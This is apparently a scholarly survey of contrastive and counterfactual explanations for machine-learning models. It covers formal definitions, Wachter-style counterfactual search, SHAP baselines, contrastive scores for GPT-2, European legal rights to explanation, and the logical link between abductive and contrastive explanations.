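Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues (2025), in *Why this and not that?*, give definitions that a computer can apply directly, at least to small models. Let *S* be a description of the case. Let *φ* be the condition under which the model gives the actual label, and *ψ* the condition under which it gives the foil. The symbol ⊨ means "guarantees", ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". For a question about a single case, the explanation consists of three statements, *θ*, *θ′* and *χ*, such that

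$$S \models \theta \wedge \chi \models \varphi \wedge \neg\psi \qquad \text{and} \qquad \theta' \wedge \chi \models \neg\varphi \wedge \psi.$$

Here *θ* is what is special about the real case, *θ′* is what would have to hold instead for the foil, and *χ* is the background that both share. The three together must be as short as possible. Among equally short solutions, the one with the longest *χ* is chosen, which keeps whatever the two sides have in common out of the contrast. For example, in explaining why one animal is a cat and another a dog, "cannot fly" belongs in *χ*, if anywhere. For a question about two real cases, the description of the second case must also guarantee *θ′* ∧ *χ*.

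Unlike most earlier formal work, this approach produces a reason for the fact as well as a change that would lead to the foil. Geibinger and colleagues also found two sensible ways to make "why *P* but not *Q*?" precise that sometimes give different answers, an ambiguity the philosophical discussion had overlooked. One way compares the shortest reason for the fact with the shortest reason for the foil. The other starts from a complete description of the case and finds the smallest change that leads to the foil.

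Their example is a classifier that labels any bird with a pouch under its beak a pelican. It labels a bird a seagull if the bird has no pouch, is small, and has either a grey wing or a white body with webbed feet. The bird in question is large and has a pouch, a white body and webbed feet. If one compares reasons, this bird is a pelican because it has a pouch, whereas a small bird with a grey wing and no pouch would be a seagull. If one looks for the smallest change, the grey wing is no longer relevant, because this bird already has a white body and webbed feet. It would only need to be small and lack a pouch to be a seagull.

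Comparing reasons and looking for the smallest change also give different answers for the strict lender. Low income is enough to guarantee a refusal, so comparing reasons gives "the lender refused because the income was below 40,000; it approves applicants who have at least 40,000 and debts of at most 10,000". The applicant's debts would have been an equally short reason for the refusal. Looking for the smallest change gives an answer that mentions both income and debts, for the refusal and for the approval. This answer seems more useful to an applicant, who might otherwise think that income was the only problem. So even stating the foil doesn't fully settle what counts as an answer.

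Geibinger and colleagues prove that most of these problems are among the hardest in a class called Σ₂ᵖ, which computer scientists believe is harder than the better-known class NP. Their program still solved them for three decision trees, three or four questions deep, that classify irises, wines and types of glass. It explained that one iris was a versicolor rather than a virginica because its petals were at most 1.65 cm wide. Both sides of the contrast had a petal length between 2.45 and 4.75 cm. (The paper's discussion says that a longer petal would have changed the label, but in the program's output a wider petal does.) The framework is therefore valuable for working out what a contrastive question means, but it is far from being a tool for large neural networks.

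### Does every why-question have a foil?

Some philosophers doubt that contrast adds anything. Dennis Temple argued in 1988 that "why *P* rather than *Q*?" just asks for an explanation of "*P* and not *Q*". If that were right, an explainer would have to account for both parts, and the foil wouldn't reduce what has to be explained. Lipton denied that the questions are equivalent, and the beetle example supports him. The beetle's six legs explain why the program said "beetle" rather than "spider", but they don't explain why it said "beetle", since ants have six legs too. A good answer to the contrastive question can therefore fail to explain "*P* and not *Q*".

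Van Bouwel and Weber accept contrastive questions but raise a different objection, which is that some why-questions have no foil. They call these plain-fact questions. A good answer to one shows how something came about by tracing an unbroken causal chain leading up to it. They think people typically ask plain-fact questions out of curiosity about how a fact fits into the world, and contrastive questions when something unexpected happens. Lewis also distinguished plain from contrastive why-questions. *Causation, Unification, and the Adequacy of Explanations of Facts* (Weber and Van Bouwel, 2009), a later paper, starts from the related view that explanations of facts can differ in structure. An AI researcher who wants to know how a network gets from pixels to the word "crow" seems to be asking a plain-fact question, with no foil in mind.

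Those who think every why-question is contrastive can answer that the foil here is simply "not crow". Lipton considered this reading of plain why-questions and saw that it removes the advantages of contrastive explanation. "Not crow" covers every way the model could have failed to say "crow", so explaining why it said "crow" rather than "not crow" amounts to giving all the causes, and the foil no longer helps to select among them.

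This reply also makes the universal claim impossible to refute, because a defender can add "rather than not" to any why-question that lacks a foil and count it as contrastive. The claim is then uninformative about what people want. To be informative, it has to imply something that could turn out false, for instance that people who ask why can usually name the alternative they have in mind, or that they accept different answers when the alternative changes. Researchers can test both. Besch and Gerstenberg have studied how people work out which foil a questioner meant, but their participants had to choose from a list of foils, so the experiment could not have revealed a question without one.

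Van Bouwel and Weber seem to be right that not all why-questions are contrastive in any useful sense. But the case for contrastive explanation in AI depends only on the weaker claim that people often have a foil in mind, and that an answer which ignores it will often miss the point, as Sutton's did. This claim implies that an explainer must first find out whether there is a foil, and which one. Miller admits that asking the person may be difficult or even infeasible, and that the system may then have to guess.

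Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon argued in 1987 that van Fraassen's theory puts no adequate limit on which factors may count as relevant, so almost anything could explain anything if the questioner's interests were strange enough. Van Fraassen had written that context only chooses among factors that science already counts as relevant, but Kitcher and Salmon did not think this was enough. Their objection has less force for a computer model. A feature that never affects the output can't explain it, whatever the questioner's interests, and anyone who can run the model can check whether a feature has an effect.

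A foil can also hide a real cause, and this seems to be the more serious problem in practice. Suppose an image classifier has learned to associate a certain photographer's watermark with birds of the crow family, so the watermark raises the scores for "crow" and "magpie" equally. Someone who asks "why a crow rather than a magpie?" will get a correct answer about plumage that leaves out the watermark, because it makes no difference between the two. Asking "why a crow rather than an emu?" would reveal it. A supporter of contrastive explanation can fairly say that both answers are correct and that people can ask more than one question. But that is little help to a developer looking for unsuspected errors, who has no particular reason to ask about emus.

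## The case for counterfactual explanation

A system that gives contrastive explanations may have to guess which alternative the questioner has in mind, but when a loan is refused, the alternative is presumably approval. Wachter and colleagues name three aims for explanations: to help the person affected understand the decision, to give them grounds to contest it, and to show them what to change to get a better decision next time.

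They argue that none of these requires an account of how the model works inside. The best neural networks of 2017 already had more than ten million adjustable numbers, or weights, and no layperson could follow what they do. Companies also have reasons not to publish their models, such as protecting trade secrets and preventing people from gaming the system. A counterfactual avoids both problems. In Wachter and colleagues' loan example, an applicant who hears that an income of £45,000 would have been enough knows that income was a reason for the refusal and has a figure to aim for. If they already earn £45,000, they also know that the bank has the wrong figure and can contest the decision.

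### How the search works

To train a neural network, a programmer keeps the example inputs fixed and adjusts the weights until the outputs are right. Wachter and colleagues do the reverse. They keep the weights fixed and adjust the input until the output is the desired one:

$$\arg\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda}\; \lambda\,\big(f(x') - y^*\big)^2 + d(x, x').$$

The first term penalizes missing the desired output *y\**. It is the squared gap between *y\** and the model's output for the altered input *x′*, multiplied by a weight *λ*. The second term is the distance between the altered input and the real input *x*. The formula takes the maximum over *λ* because a large enough *λ* makes the penalty for any miss greater than the resulting reduction in distance.

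Distances need a common scale, since a year of age and a pound of income are not comparable. Wachter and colleagues divide the change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation (MAD), a measure of its typical spread. To compute it, one takes everybody's distance from the median value and then the median of those distances. The distance is then the sum over all features *k*:

$$d(x, x') = \sum_k \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}.$$

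For the strict lender, suppose that the typical spread is 10,000 for income and 5,000 for debts, and again code approval as 1 and refusal as 0. Some of the candidates compare as follows, starting with the real application:

| Income and debts | Penalty | Distance | Total if *λ* = 1 | Total if *λ* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 and 15,000 | *λ* | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 40,000 and 15,000 | *λ* | 1 | 2 | 4 |
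| 40,000 and 10,000 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 50,000 and 5,000 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

With *λ* at 1, the total is lowest when nothing changes and the penalty applies. With *λ* at 3, it is lowest when income rises by 10,000 and debts fall by 5,000, which is the smallest change that gets the loan. Different figures for the typical spread would give the same answer here, because every approved application differs from the original by at least these amounts in both features. Most models lack this property, so the scaling affects which input counts as nearest.

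The search itself goes like this:

1. Start from a random input and a small *λ*.
2. Change the input in small steps that lower the total, using the same kind of software that trains neural networks.
3. If the output is still too far from the desired one, increase *λ* and repeat.
4. Run the whole search again from other random inputs and keep the best result, since a single run can get stuck at an input that is only better than its close neighbours.

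Searching by small steps works only where the model's output changes gradually, and the strict lender's output is flat except where it jumps. According to *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026), programs commonly use evolutionary search for models with this kind of output, such as decision trees. The search generates many variants of the input, keeps the best and varies those again.

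Wachter and colleagues tested their method on a small network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. They asked what would have to be different for each student's prediction to be average. The answers depended heavily on how they measured distance. One student with a good prediction had earlier grades averaging 3.9 and an exam score of 36. With unscaled straight-line distance, the search lowered the grades to 1.2 but raised the exam score to 38.2. Grades have a much narrower range than exam scores, so even a drastic change in them counted as small. With scaling, the search gave a more sensible answer, with grades of 3.8 and an exam score of 32.3.

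In the final version, which used the median absolute deviation, the counterfactuals did not change earlier grades for any of the five students in the results. For two of them, the counterfactuals changed race as well as the exam score. One of these two students had scored 28, and the network would have predicted an average grade if the score had been 33.5 and the student had been white. A student who learned this would have strong grounds to contest a decision based on the prediction.

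But the other three students were white, and their counterfactuals involve only the exam, although the same network made the predictions. Someone who saw only those three counterfactuals would have no reason to suspect that the network used race. Wachter and colleagues accept that large-scale statistics are probably better than individual explanations for finding systematic bias.

The method also ignores how features affect one another in the real world, which can make its results poor advice. Wachter and colleagues reply that accurate causal models are very hard to build and that counterfactuals are useful without them. Their best example is checking for mistakes in the data. If a clerk has mistyped an applicant's income, correcting it won't change the debts on file, so it is right to vary income and hold debts fixed.

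### Further requirements

The nearest input with the desired output may be impossible. In the law school test, the search treated race as a continuous number and produced values such as 0.1, when the data only allowed 0 or 1. Wachter and colleagues solved this by running the search once for each allowed value and keeping the closer result. The problem is harder with images, because a change too small for people to notice can make a classifier give a completely different label. By the formula, such a change is an excellent counterfactual. Wachter and colleagues suspect that these altered images lie just outside the space of real images, and conclude that whether an altered input is possible matters at least as much as how close it is to the original.

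Researchers now call this requirement plausibility. Černý, Němeček and colleagues (*Plausible Counterfactual Explanations of Recommendations*, 2025) define it as how likely the altered input is, judging by the training data. They explained recommendations by finding which of a user's past reviews would have to be missing for the recommended item to drop off the list. Their results show that requiring plausibility can move the counterfactual much further from the original input. On data from the review site Yelp, the nearest counterfactual removed 1.65 reviews on average. When they required the altered input to be at least as likely as the median one in the training data, the average rose to 4.16, and they found no counterfactual in 14% of cases.

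A counterfactual should also change few features, so that people can understand it. The distance formula helps by adding up absolute differences. Squaring the differences would penalize one big change more than several small ones with the same total, so the search would tend to alter every feature slightly. In Wachter and colleagues' second test, on a model of diabetes risk with eight features, each of the three counterfactuals they print changes only one or two blood measurements.

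A shorter explanation isn't always better, though. In *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020) explained why a model that used Facebook likes had picked certain users for an advertisement. For one user, the first explanation they found consisted of two fairly obscure pages. When they set the search to prefer popular pages, it returned four, including Pink Floyd and *American Idol*, which the reader is more likely to recognize.

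Some features can't change. If a system warns a man that he is at high risk of a heart attack, hearing that it would not have warned a woman doesn't help him. Fernández-Loría and colleagues deal with this by assigning each change a penalty and making the penalty for changing gender infinite, so that the search returns changes in daily habits instead. This is reasonable for advice, but the same setting would have removed race from the law school counterfactuals, and with it the students' best grounds for complaint. A company that wants to serve all three aims probably needs to run the search both with and without the fixed features.

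Two other requirements come up often. One is diversity, meaning that a person gets several different counterfactuals to choose from. Wachter and colleagues already thought that this would often be more informative than giving only the closest one, although having many valid answers also causes problems. The other is robustness, meaning that a counterfactual would still succeed under slightly different versions of the model. This matters because a bank may update its model during the year an applicant spends raising their income to the target.

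Choosing a counterfactual requires someone to judge what is plausible, easy to change or worth mentioning. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) compare counterfactuals with the "principal reasons" that US credit laws require. They argue that both kinds of explanation, which highlight some features and withhold others, are far more subjective than they appear.

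### How hard the search is

Artelt and colleagues survey what theorists have proved about deciding whether a change of at most a given size can get the desired output. Fast methods exist for decision trees, for models that compare a single weighted sum with a threshold, and for models in which raising a feature can only move the output in one direction. The strict lender is of this last kind, since more income never hurts and more debt never helps.

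For common neural networks the problem is NP-complete, so the running time of every known method can explode as the network grows, and most computer scientists believe no method avoids this. Combining several models usually makes the problem NP-complete too, even when it is easy for each model alone. Adding a plausibility requirement can have the same effect. If a neural network determines which inputs are plausible, the problem is NP-complete even when the model being explained is a single weighted sum.

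Artelt and colleagues prove that even a nearly optimal counterfactual is hard to find when the features are yes-or-no. They measure a counterfactual by the total in Wachter and colleagues' formula, the penalty plus the distance. Unless NP-complete problems can be solved quickly, no fast method can guarantee a total within a fixed multiple of the minimum, or even within a multiple that grows exponentially with the size of the model. Their proof covers neural networks with just one hidden layer, sums of decision trees, and nearest-neighbour models. For continuous features such as income, the question is mostly open.

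These results are about worst cases, and typical cases can be much easier. Černý and colleagues used a solver that looks for the exact optimum, and it needed a median of 11 seconds. For only 8.6% of the counterfactuals did it fail to prove within ten minutes that the answer was optimal. (Their recommender was linear, so a large neural network would probably have been harder.)

A counterfactual that isn't the nearest is still true, and anyone who can run the model can check it. But it can set the target too high. An applicant told that an income of 60,000 would have been enough may give up, when 45,000 would also have been enough. Artelt and colleagues suggest aiming for reasonably good counterfactuals instead of the best ones. They add that applications that need the best ones may have to do without some kinds of model. Aiming for reasonably good counterfactuals seems right for most purposes,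 provided that nobody presents the result as the smallest change that would have been enough.

### A comparison with SHAP

Fernández-Loría and colleagues define a counterfactual explanation slightly differently, as a set of features. Replacing all of them with preset values, such as the population average, changes the decision, but replacing only some of them does not.

Fernández-Loría and colleagues compared counterfactual explanations with SHAP's importance scores on a simulated lender built from real loan data. For one refused applicant, either a smaller loan or a higher income would have been enough, and SHAP, restricted to those two features, gave each a score of 0.5. If the lender were somewhat stricter, the applicant would need both changes. The counterfactual explanation would change, but both scores would still be 0.5. Similarly, SHAP would give an applicant with a low income and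 high debts the same scores whether the lender refused people with either problem or only people with both, although the applicant would need to fix both problems in the first case and only one in the second. The researchers don't call this a flaw in SHAP, because importance scores weren't designed to explain decisions of this kind.

Their Facebook study also tested whether the explanations were stable. An imaginary firm wanted to advertise to people over 50, and a model estimated each user's chance of being in that group from the pages they had liked. Because there were 10,822 possible pages, SHAP had to estimate its scores from random samples of feature combinations. The researchers ran it five times on a 34-year-old the model had selected, who had liked 64 pages. Only Paul McCartney's page was among the top three every time. The others changed from run to run and included Elvis Presley,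 Bruce Springsteen, William Shakespeare and *The Hobbit*. The counterfactual search took a tenth of a second and gave the same explanations each time, including that the firm would not have targeted this user if they had not liked Paul McCartney's page.

The instability came from the sampling, not from Shapley values themselves. With eight times as many samples, all five runs agreed on the top three pages, but each run took 21 seconds instead of 3. These times are from a laptop running 2020 software, so they are a poor guide to speeds today. The two methods also had different tasks, since SHAP had to score all 64 pages while the counterfactual search only had to find one set that worked. This case was easy for a counterfactual because the model put the user's chance of being over 50 at 42%, just above the firm's cutoff of 41.1%, and removing any one of at least five pages was enough to change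 the decision.

A test on 500 targeted users is more convincing. For those who had liked the most pages, usually only one page ranked in the top three in all five SHAP runs, while counterfactual explanations stayed fairly short. This suggests that sampled importance scores need a stability check when there are many features.

Counterfactuals of this kind also depend on a choice of preset values, much as SHAP depends on the choice of a baseline. When the researchers used averages, they found six explanations for one loan applicant's refusal, one of which was the size of the loan alone. When they used values typical of similar applicants whom the lender would approve, they found only one, a low income.

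### What European law requires

Wachter and colleagues also had a legal purpose. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect a person. When such a decision rests on a contract or on consent, Article 22 gives the person the right to have a human step in, to state their view and to contest the decision. Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The word "explanation" occurs only in recital 71, in the non-binding preamble. Wachter and colleagues concluded that there was no binding right to an explanation and proposed counterfactuals as something companies could provide anyway.

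In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that Article 15 of the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation". A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment rated her as not creditworthy. The company told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and gave her a score that suggested very good credit. An Austrian court found this insufficient for her to understand how the company had arrived at her score. A feature attribution that split the result evenly between two features would presumably have been insufficient as well.

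The Court of Justice ruled that the company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The Court added that the Austrian court "could, inter alia, find" it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell the person how far a variation in their data would have led to a different result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

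Černý and colleagues cite this passage as suggesting counterfactual explanations, but their quotation leaves out the opening words, which include "could", so it reads like a general rule. The Court left the matter to the national court and named this as one option. It also said that people must be able to understand which of their data the company used. A single counterfactual may not achieve that, since it omits every feature the model used that didn't need to change. A careful company would therefore also list the data it used, or report the effects of several changes.

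Counterfactuals also don't entirely remove the conflict over trade secrets. According to the judgment, a company that thinks the required information includes a trade secret must give it to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. A national law can't rule out access in all such cases.

*Article 86* of the EU's AI Act (text from the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk) adds a separate right to an explanation for certain high-risk uses of AI listed in an annex to the Act. It applies when an organization bases a decision on such a system's output, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person affected considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and of the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR's rules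 on automated decisions, Article 86 doesn't require the decision to be fully automated. But it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

*Article 86* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the original starting date as 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the EU postponed the obligations for high-risk systems in Annex III to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Article 86 is in a different chapter from the main requirements for those systems, so the delay may not extend to it. The article doesn't mention counterfactuals, and a bank could plausibly argue that a list of the most important features covers "the main elements of the decision".

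## The case for importance scores measured against a chosen alternative

SHAP's scores for an output add up to the difference between that output and the baseline output, so they already answer a contrastive question. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) states that question as why the model gave this output rather than its average output. But the average may be an output that no real case gets. If the strict lender approves 60% of the background applicants, its average output is 0.6, but every applicant gets either 1 (approved) or 0 (refused), and a refused applicant has no reason to ask why they got 0 rather than 0.6.

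Some researchers conclude that people don't have to choose between importance scores and contrastive explanations. Every score compares the input with a baseline, and the person asking can choose that baseline. If it matches their foil, the scores are contrastive.

### Choosing the baseline

*The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) starts from a disagreement among several methods for computing Shapley values. Each method is supposed to produce the one correct set of values, yet their results differ even when computed exactly.

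Their example is a model that recommends job applicants to a moving company. It recommends every man and no woman, and it ignores whether the applicant is good at lifting. In the invented data, 90% of applicants are men, half are good lifters, and all the good lifters are men. Three methods explain why a man who lifts well got the top score of 1:

| Method | Score for being male | Score for lifting |
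|---|---|---|
| SHAP as first defined | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.10 | 0 |
| IME | 0.50 | 0 |

The first method gives lifting half the credit only because lifting predicts sex in these data. The other two give lifting no credit but compare the man with different people. KernelSHAP compares him with the actual applicants, whose average score is already 0.9, so being male adds little. IME gives every possible feature value equal weight, so half of its comparison group is female. Both results are correct for the comparison group used.

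Merrick and Taly proved that for methods like the last two, the scores are an average of simpler scores. Write *φ*(*x*, *r*) for the Shapley values of input *x* when a single case *r* is the baseline, and *R* for the whole set of background cases. Then

$$\phi(x, R) = \mathbb{E}_{r \sim R}\big[\phi(x, r)\big].$$

This explains the strict lender's scores of −0.3. The refused applicant gets −1/2 for income and −1/2 for debts when compared with each approved applicant, and zero for both when compared with each refused one, because the outputs are the same. With 60% of the comparisons at −1/2 and 40% at zero, each score averages −0.3. The applicant presumably wanted only the comparisons with approved applicants. If *r* is the applicant's sister, the scores address Miller's other kind of question, which compares two real cases.

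An average can also hide a feature's effect. One of Merrick and Taly's models predicted 210 bike rentals for one hour, and the hour of the day got an average score of only 3 rentals. But in over 60% of the comparisons with individual reference cases, the hour of the day had the largest score of any feature. It raised the prediction relative to some cases and lowered it relative to others, so its effects nearly cancelled out in the average.

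Merrick and Taly want the person who asks for the explanation to choose the reference cases deliberately. They draw on psychology, including norm theory, which holds that people judge an event by comparing it with the normal alternatives it brings to mind. If grading software gives an essay a B+, it makes sense to compare it with essays that got an A−, the next grade up, rather than with every essay.

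They tried this on a model that predicts whether borrowers from the online lender Lending Club will default. They set a cutoff that accepts 15% of applications, which rejected one applicant with a high income and a predicted risk of 0.28. When they compared this applicant with all applications, the number of recently opened accounts got a score of 0.10, while credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each got 0.00. But the cutoff rejects most of those applications too. When they compared the applicant with accepted applications only, recent accounts got 0.11 and the other three features got between 0.02 and 0.03 each. Together, those three made up nearly a third of the gap between this applicant and the accepted ones. Recent accounts remained the most important feature, but someone who relied on the first comparison would have thought that three relevant features had no effect.

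When people have no particular foil in mind, Merrick and Taly suggest grouping the reference cases that produce similar scores. They did this for a well-educated person for whom another model predicted a surprisingly low chance of earning over $50,000. More than half of the reference cases were so similar to this person that there was little to explain. The low prediction was mostly due to having no capital gains when compared with one small group, and mostly due to education when compared with another, even though the person had a lot of it. Each group is a possible foil, and the person can pick the one they were wondering about.

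### Counterfactuals as the baseline

Even a baseline of approved applicants may consist mostly of people nothing like the person asking. Somebody with a new account and no mortgage learns little from a comparison with homeowners who have banked there for decades. In *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations*, Albini, Long and colleagues (2022) build a separate baseline for each applicant from that applicant's counterfactuals. In their experiments, these were the 100 most similar training cases that got the other decision. The method, CF-SHAP, then computes Shapley values as usual.

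Albini and colleagues noticed that applicants still can't tell from the scores whether to raise or lower a feature. Two applicants can have similar scores for the same feature even though one needs to raise it and the other needs to lower it. CF-SHAP therefore adds an arrow to each score. The arrow points up if the applicant's value for that feature is below the average of their counterfactuals and down if it is above.

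The CF-SHAP paper tests its scores by simulating applicants who act on their explanations. Each applicant changes only the few features with the highest scores against them, in the direction the explanation's arrows point, until the decision flips. The paper measures how far they had to move in percentiles, so going from the 40th to the 60th percentile of income counts as 20 points. On two sets of credit data and one of wine ratings, CF-SHAP led to the smaller move more often than SHAP did with any of three ordinary baselines. The advantage tended to grow when applicants could change more features.

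The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the baseline. CF-SHAP's arrows were specific to each applicant, whereas the ordinary versions of SHAP used one set for everyone, based on correlations in the training data. Some of the improvement may therefore come from better arrows. Albini and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody knows how real people would act on such explanations.

Meulemeester, De Oliveira and Martens (2023), in *Calculating and Visualizing Counterfactual Feature Importance Values*, go further by using a single counterfactual. Their method, CounterShapley, needs another method to find the counterfactual first, then divides the change in output among the features that changed. In their example, a model rejects a credit card application from a 20-year-old with a salary of $1,200 but would accept it at age 28 with a salary of $4,000. The model's score rises from 0.2 to 0.95,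 and CounterShapley attributes 53.3% of the rise to salary and 46.7% to age. It takes less computation than SHAP because it considers only combinations of the features that changed.

### Scoring the gap between two outputs

Another way to build a foil into an importance score is to keep the baseline unchanged and score the difference between the output for the fact and the output for the foil. This suits models with many possible outputs.

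Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, measured importance against a chosen alternative in GPT-2, a language model from 2019. A language model picks each word from tens of thousands of candidates, and the word has to fit the grammar, the topic and the tone. An ordinary importance score mixes the evidence for all of these. Given "Can you stop the dog from", GPT-2 continues with "barking", and ordinary methods usually give the highest score to the word just before the prediction, here "from". That makes sense because a verb after "from" has to end in "-ing", but it doesn't explain why GPT-2 chose "barking" over "crying" or "walking".

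Their solution was to explain the logit difference, the gap between the model's raw scores for the chosen word and for a foil. Write *q*(*t*) for the raw score of the chosen word, *q*(*f*) for that of the foil, and *xᵢ* for the list of numbers that represents the *i*-th word of the prompt. One of their three contrastive scores is

$$S^*_i = \nabla_{x_i}\big[q(t) - q(f)\big] \cdot x_i.$$

This score is the gradient of the difference, multiplied by the word's representation. It is positive for words that push the model towards the chosen word and away from the foil. When Yin and Neubig asked why GPT-2 chose "barking" instead of "crying", the important word was "dog", since dogs bark but don't typically cry. When the foil was "walking", the important word was "stop", presumably because people more often want to stop a dog from barking than from walking.

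They first tested the scores on grammar. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", the word that rules out "herself" is "teenagers", so a good explanation of why a model predicts "themselves" instead of "herself" should rank "teenagers" highly. Across 12 kinds of sentence like this one, the contrastive scores generally ranked the right word higher than the ordinary scores did, and the ordinary scores did not always do better than random numbers. The contrastive scores' advantage was usually larger when the right word came further before the predicted word.

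Then they ran a simulation study, which tests whether explanations help people predict a model's output. Ten graduate students in machine learning saw sentences with the next word missing and guessed which of two words GPT-2 had preferred. They made 4,000 guesses in total, some without any explanation and some with one of four kinds. Two of the four used the gradient as above, and the other two used erasure, which measures how the model's output changes when a word is removed from the prompt.

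| Explanation | Correct guesses | Students found it useful |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | – |
| Gradient, ordinary | 64.0% | 62.1% |
| Gradient, contrastive | 65.6% | 63.9% |
| Erasure, ordinary | 63.1% | 46.5% |
| Erasure, contrastive | 64.6% | 64.9% |

Naming the foil improved the students' accuracy by about one and a half percentage points with either method. Yin and Neubig report that the difference is statistically significant, but it is small, and the task favoured contrastive explanations because the students were always choosing between two given words. They did much worse when GPT-2 had picked the wrong word, guessing correctly 48% of the time without an explanation and 52% with a contrastive one, where chance would give 50%. The study therefore supports adding a foil to an importance score, but it doesn't show that doing so helps people foresee a model's mistakes.

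Different methods can also give different scores for the same foil. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which GPT-2 has to choose between "has" and "have", and the subject of the verb is "report". All three of Yin and Neubig's contrastive methods failed to pick out "report", and their scores differed from one another. Ferrando and colleagues instead split the logit difference into the amounts that each layer adds to it, and traced these back to the words of the prompt. This method picked out "report", and its scores matched the grammar better in general.

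*Contrastive Concept Importance* (Visser, Roberts and Hammer, July 2026) applied the same idea to image classifiers. The method scores concepts instead of pixels. Concepts are recurring visual patterns that a program extracts from the network's internal activity, ten for each label. The method then uses Integrated Gradients, with "no concepts present" as the baseline, to divide the gap between two labels' raw scores among the concepts.

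The main example is the beagle and the English foxhound, two similar dogs that the classifier often confuses. One of the ten beagle concepts counted strongly in favour of "foxhound". An ordinary list of important beagle concepts would not have shown this, and a reader might have taken the concept as evidence of a beagle. Another concept was very important for "beagle" in general but mattered much less for telling the two breeds apart.

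Visser and colleagues also split each concept's score into its effect on the first label and its effect on the second. Many of the beagle concepts raised the raw scores for both breeds, so these effects largely cancelled out. Showing both effects partly solves the problem that a foil can hide a real cause. A watermark that favours "crow" and "magpie" equally would have a combined score near zero, but the split would show two large effects that move the combined score in opposite directions.

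To check that the scores matched the classifier's behaviour, Visser and colleagues removed the two top-ranked concepts for each of 202 pairs of labels. This generally changed the gap between the labels more than removing two random concepts did. For concepts that favour the foil, removing the top-ranked ones also had clearly more effect than removing the top concepts from an ordinary ranking. But ten concepts capture only part of the network's activity, and they advise caution about the size of the scores rather than their order and sign. Each label also has its own concepts, so there is no common set for comparing all the labels.

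### Necessary and sufficient features

Importance scores and counterfactuals can still disagree about which features matter. Counterfactuals track necessity, and Mothilal and colleagues think the disagreement arises because LIME and SHAP lean towards sufficiency. A feature is necessary for an output to the extent that changing it alone would change the output. It is sufficient to the extent that keeping it fixed would preserve the output whatever happened to the other features.

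They illustrate this with a model that outputs 1 if 0.45*x*₁ + 0.1*x*₂ is at least 0.5, where both features lie between 0 and 1. At an input of (1, 1), the sum is 0.55, so the output is 1. LIME and SHAP give *x*₁ most of the credit because its weight is larger. But a counterfactual can flip the output by changing either feature alone, lowering *x*₁ to 0.88 or *x*₂ to 0.49. The two features differ more in sufficiency. If the other feature is equally likely to take any value in its range, keeping *x*₁ at 1 preserves the output half the time, while keeping *x*₂ at 1 preserves it only about 11% of the time.

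Mothilal and colleagues tested the top features from LIME and SHAP on three income and credit datasets by searching for counterfactuals that changed only one of the top three features. On German credit data with 20 features, this succeeded less than half the time, and often less than 30% of the time, while changing features outside the top three almost always worked. The comparison is lopsided because 17 features offer many more possibilities than one, as the researchers partly concede. But the top features did no better on sufficiency. On two of the three datasets, the search almost always found a counterfactual even with a top feature held fixed.

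The claim that importance scores lean towards sufficiency is less certain than the claim that counterfactuals track necessity. Shapley values in particular seem to mix sufficiency and necessity.

### An exact link in logic

Formal explainable AI replaces these matters of degree with guarantees, and there the relationship is exact. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, consider two kinds of feature sets. The first kind, an abductive explanation, fixes the output. As long as the features in the set *A* keep their values, the output stays the same whatever the others do:

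$$\forall x': \; \big(x'_i = x_i \text{ for all } i \in A\big) \Rightarrow f(x') = f(x).$$

The second kind is the contrastive explanation as this field defines it, a set *C* of features whose change can alter the output:

$$\exists x': \; \big(x'_j = x_j \text{ for all } j \notin C\big) \text{ and } f(x') \neq f(x).$$

Both kinds of explanation must be minimal, meaning that they include no unnecessary features. For the refused applicant, either low income or high debts alone is enough to guarantee refusal, so the decision can change only if both change.

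Ignatiev and colleagues proved that each collection determines the other. Every set that can alter the output is a minimal "hitting set" of the sets that fix it, meaning it includes at least one feature from each of them and nothing superfluous. The reverse also holds. If a change leaves an output-fixing set untouched, that set still guarantees the old output. If a change touches every such set, the remaining features no longer guarantee the old output, so some values for the changed features must give a new one. The applicant has to change both income and debts because either alone is enough to fix the refusal.

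*A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* (Cuartas Granada, Ignatiev and Stuckey, 2026) gives a slightly richer example. A simple program accepts some strings of letters and rejects others, including "accc". Two minimal sets of letters are each enough to guarantee the rejection: the first and second, or the first and fourth. The string can therefore be made acceptable by changing the first letter, which is in both sets ("bccc"), or by changing the second and fourth, one from each set ("abcd"). The third letter does not need to change.

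The link is useful because a program that finds one kind of set can be used to find the other. It also leads back to importance scores, as Cuartas Granada and colleagues describe a score equal to the share of output-fixing sets that include a feature. In "accc", the first letter gets 1, the second and fourth get 1/2 each, and the third gets 0. For the strict lender, income and debts get 1/2 each, the same size as their Shapley values against an approved applicant. This agreement is partly coincidental. If a more lenient lender refused only people with both problems, each feature would get 1 on this measure but would still have a Shapley value of size 1/2.

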